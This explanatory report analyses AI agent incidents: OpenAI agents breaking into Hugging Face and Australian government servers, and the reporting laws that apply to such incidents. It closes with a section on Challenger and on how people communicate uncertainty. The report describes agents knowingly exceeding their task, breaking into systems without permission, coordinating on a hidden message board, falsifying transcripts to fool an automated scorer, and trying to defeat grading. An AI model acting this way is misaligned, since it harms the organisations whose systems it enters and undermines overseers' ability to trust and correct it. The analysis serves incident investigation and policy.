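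The table alone hardly supports that conclusion, since 97 and 89 are close. The conclusion depends on Sol's choice of a main reason for each agent. The investigators had no time to check those choices in detail, and they thought the two reasons were often hard to tell apart. If 15 of the 60 agents Sol assigned to the scorer were mainly looking for solutions, the two motives would be tied at 45 each.

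The agents' earlier actions are better evidence, and don't depend on Sol's labels. The agents already knew how to calculate their flags, and many had decided that their tasks were impossible. Such an agent has little use for an answer key but a strong reason to find out how the scorer would treat its answer. Learning about the scorer was therefore probably the main motive, though the 60 to 30 split is much less certain.

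Many agents also lacked a clear plan. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that old logs might contain something new. Another, which had been directing much of the cheating research, hoped that Hugging Face hosted the programs the agents were trying to break into. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no sign of this.

The agents also recognised that they were going beyond their task. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part.

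### How far to trust what the agents wrote

The agents wrote openly about cheating and about attacking a company without permission. An agent trying to make its conduct look innocent would probably not have written that, so the statements are fairly good evidence of what the agents were pursuing.

A thought's absence from a chain of thought is weaker evidence than its presence, because the chain can be incomplete, as Astra's often was. The investigators found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. They also found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but found none that alerted one.

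The agents also falsified some of the records. Because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts, they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain clear cases of this. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" instead.

Every case of falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious test. They expect that they missed some, because an early search for deception had not picked up the practice and subtler falsification would be harder to notice. A separate search found no sign that agents had tried to falsify their reasoning. The falsification still weakens the evidence for the inferred motive indirectly, because investigators check what an agent wrote against its recorded actions, and some of those records are false.

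Another difficulty is that GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. It wrote well over a thousand pages for the investigators, who could check only a small part of them. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and in one case an analysis agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

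Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed. They had little choice but to use AI, because three people could not have read the material in six days, but they could have relied less on one model. If a model from another developer had labelled the same 100 transcripts, and a person had read even 20 of them, they would have had some measure of how reliable the figures of 60 and 30 were.

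In November 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed staff, that some internal models had given misleading explanations. This is another reason to check a model's account against something the model did not write. But unnamed sources are weak evidence, and the report does not show that Sol misled these investigators.

The investigators did not give numerical probabilities for most of their conclusions, but they expressed different degrees of confidence.

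| Conclusion | Confidence expressed |
|---|---|
| Two OpenAI models supplied the attackers | "Vast majority or all"; a few others possible |
| Agents did not materially alter the message board's records | Alteration "unlikely", but not ruled out |
| Agents knew the attack was outside their task | "Strong evidence", from 10 to 30 transcripts |
| The main motive was to learn about the scorer | "Seemed" so; labels not checked in detail |
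| Agents seldom tried to hide from people | Few and weak examples; stronger ones not ruled out |
| No agent erased its own past actions from its transcript by 13 July | None found, but not ruled out |

### What made them willing to do it

The motive explains why Hugging Face looked useful to the agents, but not why they were prepared to break into it, since wanting information does not usually lead people to break in to get it.

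The investigators came closest to a cause when they found that impossible tasks in ExploitGym had driven agents to search widely for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If every task had been equally likely to come up, their share would have been 22%. Some of the difference may arise because an agent that solves its task stops working and has less time to find a message board. Even so, the attack is hard to explain without the impossible tasks.

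Two fairly simple experiments could test this part of the explanation. OpenAI could run the same agents on solvable tasks only, or tell them that the scorer checks only the flag. If agents in the second test handed in their flags and stopped, their mistake about the scorer was probably a necessary part of the cause. The research model is no longer available, so the tests would have to use GPT-5.6 Sol or another substitute, which might behave differently.

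OpenAI offers two explanations, both involving training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed". OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents legitimately work in teams. Its monitors found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common over the course of a training run.

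Both explanations are plausible, but a model might also do more of both things for other reasons as it becomes more capable and persistent. The investigators could not examine either explanation under the agreed terms, but one OpenAI researcher told them that agents had learned to collaborate in some training tasks, which might be why the agents treated messages from strangers as instructions.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. The investigators did not assess this claim, though they thought the classifiers OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

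### How the public account changed

On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. Announcing this the next day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, and that "all evidence suggests" they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". It called its findings preliminary, but "all evidence" was a strong phrase for an explanation it had begun to work out a day earlier.

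On 24 July Fortune (2026) quoted a demand from within the industry to know how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report when its review was complete. Meanwhile the first explanation, that the goal was to steal test solutions, spread and appeared in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

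The investigators' understanding also kept changing. After the first visit, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions. After the second, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. They did not discover the falsified records until the third visit.

By the time the outside investigators published on 26 August, they considered the scorer the more important motive. OpenAI's own account, published the same day, still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver". Further down, it explained that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right flag because of a check they expected the scorer to make. The two accounts largely agree on the events but give different main reasons for them.

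An executive or official briefed on 21 July would have understood that the models were trying to get the answers. Guarding the answers better, the obvious remedy, would do little about agents that already have them and are studying how to defeat the marking. Such agents are a more serious problem for a company that relies on automated checks to supervise its models. The executive or official also would not have known that hundreds of agents had worked together through a secret message board, because OpenAI first disclosed this on 5 August, according to Fortune.

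Some decisions did not depend on the agents' motive. OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems at once and took the research model out of use. Both steps made sense whether the agents were looking for answers or for information about the scorer. The early explanation was a poor basis only for measures that assumed it was complete, such as a new rule about where companies may store test solutions.

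OpenAI had already acted on an incomplete explanation before the attack. On 4 July, heavy use by agents brought down the shared software store. The security team fixed a known vulnerability and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase an earlier message board. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. Another team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. The repair fixed the outage but not what had led agents to use the store this way, and the agents had a new board running within about a day.

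### Who controlled the inquiry

OpenAI set the dates, agreed to the questions and could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators' private version had more than a hundred quotations, but OpenAI allowed them to quote the agents' reasoning in only thirty places, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used, which someone looking for the cause would want to examine first.

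As a safeguard, the investigators kept the right to say at the top of the report whether anything important was missing. They state that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." Readers have to take their word for this, but the statement is still useful because a refusal to make it would have been a warning.

Critics objected to calling a report independent when the company under investigation can edit it and decide whether to invite its authors again. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. In OpenAI's favour, it twice invited the investigators back when they said their data were incomplete, and gave them the transcripts that exposed the gaps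 in their earlier drafts.

The objection applies more strongly to the choice of questions than to the answers. The investigators describe their doubts so fully that OpenAI is unlikely to have softened the main findings much. But OpenAI left training out of the agreement, which ensured that the only outside investigators with this level of access would not examine the incident's cause.

### METR's proposal for finding the cause

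METR had asked for much broader investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or closely review these investigations. Investigators would try to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

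The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read nearly complete transcripts and interview staff, which are two of the four things METR considers necessary. They could not do the other two, which are running every model involved to try to reproduce the behaviour and searching the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining, which would test OpenAI's idea that training in teamwork led to the secret messages.

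The Hugging Face attack is unlikely to have been a complete exception. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents at major AI companies in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from test environments or covering their tracks. The report does not show that the incidents had the same cause. It also does not show how common they are, because a collection of known incidents does not include the number of tasks that passed without one.

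METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI was useful as a narrower investigation, but it is no substitute for a full one, which would also need the company to preserve the evidence in a usable form. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, and even its own researchers could not access it. This was a sensible way to prevent another attack, but it meant that nobody could rerun the agents under different conditions. A developer that wants to find the cause of such an incident would have to keep the model somewhere secure where investigators can still test it.

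## What governments were told, and what reporting laws require

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI searched its records for other organisations that its models had broken into. In mid-August it found that an agent had opened non-public files on a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agency did not know about this until OpenAI told it four weeks later, and the Australian public found out two weeks after that.

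Australian officials could not examine the model or its training, so they depended on OpenAI for any explanation of what the model had done, and no law clearly required OpenAI to give them one.

### From the break-in to the repair

Most of the dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline.

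OpenAI had asked the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent was running on an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that gives researchers aggregate figures, and found that it could make the server run commands without an account or password. This happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so reports give both dates.

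OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Agency staff saw the email the next afternoon, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and took the website offline that evening.

The website therefore stayed open to the same attack for 88 days. OpenAI did not discover the break-in for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days before telling the agency. The agency took another five days to read the email, check it and take the website offline. If OpenAI had sent the same email on 12 August, and the agency had worked at the same speed, the website would have gone offline on 17 August.

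OpenAI did not need to know why the agent had behaved this way to send that email. In the passages Information Age quotes, OpenAI describes how the agent got in and what it did on the server, and offers a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency was able to find the security hole even though these passages do not explain what made the model do it.

### Facts that changed after the first report

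In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had "found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Eight days later, a briefing for Gallagher stated that there was no evidence that anyone's records, credentials "or data were accessed, altered or deleted". This claim was stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI had also written in the email that the agent read internal program files and settings and created a small test file.

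OpenAI then changed its account in an apology published on 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the statement, in which OpenAI said that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. In the quoted text, OpenAI does not explain why the earlier email had ruled out credentials, or what the credentials were for. They may have been passwords that the server's own software used, which would not expose any patients. Still, a minister relying on the first briefing would have had no reason to ask whether anyone had replaced them.

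A similar correction followed the government's first public statement. On 24 September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the Medicare break-in and said he knew of three other websites that OpenAI's models might have interacted with. His deputy, Richard Marles, said those interactions appeared to have been "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. Four days later, OpenAI described them in more detail:

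- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible.
- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a public mapping tool had returned settings and activity logs as well as statistics.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents had downloaded what appeared to be public data, but had also tried to bypass access controls and failed.

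OpenAI reported no access to individual medical or crime records at any of the three, so Marles was probably right that the public had suffered little harm. But failed attempts to get past access controls are not normal use, and they matter to anyone judging how the model behaves.

### How the agent got in, and why it tried

In its explanation of the Medicare break-in, OpenAI said it trains models on research questions so that they learn to find and analyse public information. According to the company, the model "had difficulty obtaining that information", found a way to gain non-public access, and then read technical files and source code while still looking for the answer. OpenAI said it had neither authorised nor intended this.

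Officials can learn from this what the agent was after, but not why it was willing to break into a server to get it. Much the same was true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Training may have rewarded a correct figure without checking how the model obtained it, which would call for a different reward. The model may have failed to distinguish between a fault to work around and a limit set by the website's owner, which would call for examples of where a task ends. Or it may have recognised the limit and carried on, which would be the most worrying. The agent's written reasoning might help to separate the last two explanations, but the statement that IT-Online reproduces contains none of it.

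Lacking an explanation for the agent's behaviour, Australian ministers compared it to a person. Marles said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" after being refused some information, and Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". These are fair descriptions of the events, but they also suggest deliberate defiance, which nobody had established.

Most of OpenAI's remedies did not depend on settling the question. It blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and gave models stored copies of web pages instead. It also said that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff, which implies that its monitoring in June did not. A model without a live connection cannot break into a government server, whatever it learned in training. The controls are much less informative about how a similar model would behave for a customer who gives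 it live access, because that depends on its training and on the safeguards in the public product.

### Questions in Sydney

On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Kwon's clearest answers were about facts. He agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, and said that OpenAI had found no cases involving Australian websites beyond those already public. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* puts the number of government websites at five or more and adds that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes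 of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, so the totals could rise.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar break-ins in Australia. How reassuring this is depends on the search's recall, meaning the share of such break-ins it would detect. Reports of the hearing do not give a recall figure for either company.

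The reported questions about causes mostly concerned why OpenAI had delayed. Kwon said the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to the organisations affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that, when asked why the company had not contacted ministers, he said staff had thought of the matter as a technical one and looked for technical counterparts. His answers explain the company's conduct, but not what in the model's training had produced the agent's behaviour.

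Kwon listed precautions against another incident but, in the published reports, did not estimate how likely one was. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training and would notify organisations even before it fully understood an event. As evidence, he cited another hack, which OpenAI had reported to the New South Wales government the week before, within 48 hours, much faster than 29 days. KBC does not report when that hack took place. If the agent broke in that week, it did so after OpenAI had announced the block on live internet access, and someone on the committee should have asked how that was possible.

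On September 18, one of Gallagher's staff read that OpenAI had set deadlines for publishing such incidents and asked whether the Medicare case was covered. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief of information security, later replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. The government was still checking its logs and also had not told the public, so some of the pressure to wait came from the government.

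Some American officials asked for evidence before explanations. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

In Australia, the case led to a taskforce and an urgent review of how the government handles AI incidents. By late November the government planned dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. It had also been considering a mandatory reporting scheme, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome.

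### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

The deadlines that worried Gallagher's staff came from OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September. The company wrote it after Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and written about 18,000 posts there. OpenAI had known about the episode but had not told the public. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI's reasons were that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

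Under OpenAI's framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour, any employee can flag an incident. Reviewers then assess what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but has no deadline for complex cases.

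If the framework had existed on 12 August, and OpenAI had counted from that day, the deadline would have been 20 August for a simple case and 28 August for one needing minor investigation. But OpenAI classes cases that may require telling a third party as complex, and complex cases have no deadline. The Medicare break-in would probably have been one of these, even though a third party with an open security hole benefits most from hearing quickly. Kwon's promise in October to notify such organisations at once is therefore more useful to them than the framework.

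The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes the framework as a way to inform the public even before OpenAI has investigated an incident or reduced the risk. OpenAI published six cases with the framework, including one from October 2025, and cautioned that these individual examples did not show how often models misbehave.

OpenAI defended its earlier silence partly by saying that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, in a statement quoted by Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had already signed such a standard, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's defence still has some merit, because the code did not clearly cover the wiki incident.

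### Three sets of legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports and lists what they should contain. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought most of it into line with California's law.

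| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Close to California's |
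| Deadline | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
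| What it must say about cause | The chain of events at first; a root cause analysis by the final report | No analysis of cause; a short, plain statement of what happened and why it qualifies | Close to California's |
| Can the first report be incomplete? | Yes. The developer records what is missing, updates the report at least every four weeks, and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. | Yes. The developer may file an amended report. | Apparently, as in California |

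The code deals most directly with an unknown cause. A developer can meet the five-day deadline without knowing why the model acted as it did, if it reports the events and states what it doesn't yet know. It must then keep investigating. California allows a developer to correct its report but does not require it to, so a state official may never learn the cause.

Even the code calls for less than its term "root cause analysis" suggests. It calls for a description of the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. It does not expressly call for an explanation of which part of training made the model produce those outputs. OpenAI's account of the Medicare break-in, which covers the task, the difficulty and the missing safeguards, might largely satisfy it.

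The deadline for the final report also depends on when the incident is resolved. A company could close the security hole and call the incident resolved. Its final report would then be due 60 days later, even if the reasons for the model's behaviour were still unknown.

### The Medicare break-in under these laws

California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in killed or injured nobody, and one involving aggregate health statistics falls far short of that threshold. The law also requires a report in one case where no harm is needed, when a model deceives its own developer. But the agent got past an Australian agency's controls, and OpenAI has not reported that the agent deceived OpenAI in doing so. New York's law would probably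 not have required a report either, had it been in force.

The European position is less clear. The agent ran commands on somebody else's server without permission, which sounds like a cybersecurity breach, but lawyers could disagree about whether it was a serious one. The break-in also took place in Australia, outside the EU. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so the exemption may or may not cover an unreleased model working on the live internet.

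OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties. It covers models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses only internally, where the risk comes from getting round human oversight. Under the framework, OpenAI checks each incident against the reporting laws and also considers whether it is advisable to contact anyone else. That second judgement was the one relevant to Services Australia, and the framework sets no time limit for it.

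If the laws had applied, and OpenAI had become aware on 12 August, its report would have been due on 15 August under New York's deadline, 17 August under the EU code and 27 August under California's. OpenAI sent its email two weeks after the California deadline.

Under all three sets of rules, even a timely report would have gone to a regulator in Brussels, California or New York. None of the rules requires a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's model has broken into its systems, so a regulator would have had to pass the warning on to Canberra. Ordinary data-breach laws do not fill this gap. Australia's law applies only when personal information is involved, and it puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which in this case did not know of the break-in.

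### A shift that has harmed nobody

The increased use of the word "goblin" by OpenAI's models would not have triggered any of these reporting duties, and few people would want it to, since a regulator could do nothing with the figure. But because the duties depend on a shift's effects, not its possible causes, the laws treat a harmless symptom of a serious training fault the same way as a harmless quirk.

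The deadlines would not apply to GPT-6 Astra's fall in monitorability, because it hurt nobody and was not an incident. But it weakened a safeguard that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour, and other legal duties cover safeguards. Under the EU code, a developer writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and has to update that document if it has good reason to think the justification no longer holds. OpenAI accepts this in its governance framework, where it says it records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" that would undermine its reasoning. The framework also lists the ability to reliably evade chain-of-thought monitoring as one mark of a model at the second of its three levels of loss-of-control risk.

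OpenAI might have had to tell the EU's AI Office about the fall even without knowing its cause. That depends on how much its safety case relied on reading Astra's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. California requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model and to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. A shift like Astra's might appear in either, but only if the developer decides it changes the risk.

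Most shifts that a monitoring team will see, such as a sudden rise in refusals or a "deception" feature that is 40% more active, fall between these two examples. The developer usually decides alone whether to tell anyone outside the organisation about them.

### Whether to report before the cause is known

The Medicare case strongly supports early reporting, because the agency could act on the facts alone. While OpenAI investigated, anyone else who found the same flaw could have exploited it. A business whose model starts behaving oddly can likewise check the output by hand as soon as it hears of the problem.

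One argument against reporting early is that early accounts can be wrong. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack gave a motive that outside investigators later considered secondary, and the account kept circulating. The Medicare email gave no cause, so it could not spread a wrong one, but its statement about credentials was wrong and reached a minister. OpenAI had already had that incident on file for 29 days, which suggests that the delay gave it less certainty than Kwon's explanation implies.

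Early reports also take up other people's time. Services Australia needed overnight security analysts and penetration testers to confirm one email. OpenAI has sent notices to more than 100 organisations. If every developer reported every odd event, agencies would have to sort the urgent notices from the rest, and an important one might sit in a shared inbox for longer than a day and a half. This is a good reason to limit what triggers a report, but a poor reason to delay a warning about a security hole that is known to be open.

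Companies also fear that what they report will be used against them. Australia was considering whether the Medicare break-in had broken the law, and OpenAI faced calls for legal action. A lawyer might well advise a company to say nothing about a cause until it is sure. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had kept quiet about the wiki, though a spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation. A company that searches its records thoroughly will also find more to report than one that barely looks, so it may appear less safe.

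California's law reduces some of this risk. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. These provisions protect a company whose first explanation turns out to be wrong, but they do not protect it from a lawsuit over the incident itself, and the records exemption keeps the reports from the public.

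The case is stronger for reporting early and explaining the cause later, as the EU code allows. The objections about error and legal exposure mostly concern explanations, while early reports are useful mostly for facts such as which system the model entered, and when and how it got in. The code does not require developers to send those facts to the organisation that can use them. Kwon has promised that OpenAI will now do so, but no law requires it of OpenAI or any other developer.

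## How people read statements of uncertainty

An early report is useful only if its readers understand how much the writers do not know. A well-documented failure of this kind preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might stop the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets from working. They could not prove it, and managers approved the launch. Challenger broke apart the next day, 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

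### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle's boosters were built in segments, and rubber rings called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had found soot and erosion at the seals after several earlier flights. The coldest of these flights was in January 1985, with the seals at 53°F (12°C). The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

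In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later described the call to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. When someone on the call asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" compared with earlier flights. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to count against cold as the explanation. Boisjoly replied that a colder flight had left much more soot.

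A NASA manager said he was appalled by the advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private, took about 30, and came back recommending launch. They still called the temperature a concern but said the data were inconclusive.

Bob Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, first presented the advice to wait, then changed his mind. He told the commission that NASA had always expected his company to prove that the rocket was ready to fly. That night the company was trying to prove that it wasn't: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The lack of evidence would normally have stopped a launch, but this time it became a reason to go ahead.

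NASA's managers then left the doubt out of what they told their superiors. Late that night Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, spoke to Arnold Aldrich, a senior official responsible for the launch. He described bad weather where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument about the seals, which he considered settled. At 5 a.m. William Lucas, the director of Mulloy's centre, heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried and that everyone now agreed. Lucas said later that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch. People tend to say such things after a disaster, but he had no chance to object because he had not heard about the dispute.

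The same thing had happened a year earlier, after the cold flight of January 1985. Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis concluding that low temperature made leaks more likely. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, by the time the analysis reached NASA's top-level review, it was a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature.

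### The comparison nobody had made

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. That night, the managers looked at the temperatures of the flights on which seals had been damaged, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

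If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest would have been

$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx 0.3\%$$

This somewhat overstates the case, because the commission chose the dividing line between warm and cold flights after seeing the results. It would still have been a much better answer to the 75°F flight than Boisjoly's photographs of soot.

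The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, adds that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had collected in one place by then.

Boisjoly could have explained the danger without a probability of disaster, which the comparison would not have given him because all 24 flights had returned safely. He could have said, "Seals were damaged on all four of our coldest flights and on three of the other 20. Tomorrow will be 27 degrees colder than our coldest flight so far. We do not know whether the seals will hold."

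### One in 100 or one in 100,000

People at NASA also disagreed about how dangerous the shuttle was in general. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

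When Feynman looked at the space shuttle's main engines, he found a less clear division between engineers and managers. NASA's managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000 and NASA's engineers put it at 1 in 300, but engineers at the company that made the engines put it at 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Officials often cited the success of earlier flights as evidence of safety. It was very weak evidence. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would be

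$$0.99^{24} \approx 79\%$$

If the chance of failure on each flight was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the probability of the shuttle's record of safe flights was almost 100%. That is only about 1.3 times the probability under the engineers' estimate, so the record gave little reason to prefer the managers' figure. An AI developer that has seen no harm in the first weeks after an unexplained shift in a system's behaviour has equally little evidence that a rare harm will not occur.

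Feynman also noticed an ambiguity in a NASA document, which stated that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

### Recklessness or a mistake

Feynman compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette because officials treated each safe return as permission to take the same risk again. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagrees. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she began her research expecting to find misconduct but learned from NASA's records that managers had consistently followed the agency's rules.

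In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes how a disastrous mistake developed over years. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged seals, engineers analysed the damage, made repairs and concluded that the next flight would be safe, until damage that the design had never allowed for seemed normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, she insists that no one was playing Russian roulette, because engineers and managers both believed their analysis. The warnings they received were weak and inconsistent, and reports lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy.

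Vaughan explains better than the commission why competent people accepted the risk for so long, though this does not excuse the failure to compare cold and warm flights. Her account is also more worrying for anyone who writes warnings, because it suggests that replacing the managers would not have solved the problem. Other conscientious managers who received the same incomplete evidence would probably have made the same mistake.

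### What readers think "very likely" means

Writers without an exact figure may use words such as "likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, has given such words fixed meanings. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" means above 66%, "unlikely" means below 33% and "very unlikely" means below 10%.

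*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the IPCC's words for probability as the IPCC defines them. The researchers recruited 223 volunteers, about 60% of them students, through a newsletter at the University of Illinois. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and gave the lowest, highest and most likely probabilities they thought each sentence was meant to convey. Some saw only the words, while others could open the IPCC's definitions whenever they liked. Very few in either group gave ranges that lay entirely within the IPCC's own.

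| Phrase | Correct range, definitions available | Correct range, words only |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Likely | 16.4% | 7.7% |
| Unlikely | 23.9% | 9.2% |
| Very unlikely | 7.5% | 4.6% |

The scoring was strict, so someone who thought "very likely" meant 85% to 95% counted as only partly right. Most people's answers overlapped with the official range in this way. Strict scoring explains less of the results for "very unlikely", because 52% of the people who had the definitions gave a range entirely above 10%, which is entirely outside the official range. The wording may have contributed, since the researchers had rewritten some sentences as double negatives, such as one about how unlikely it was that heatwaves would not become more frequent.

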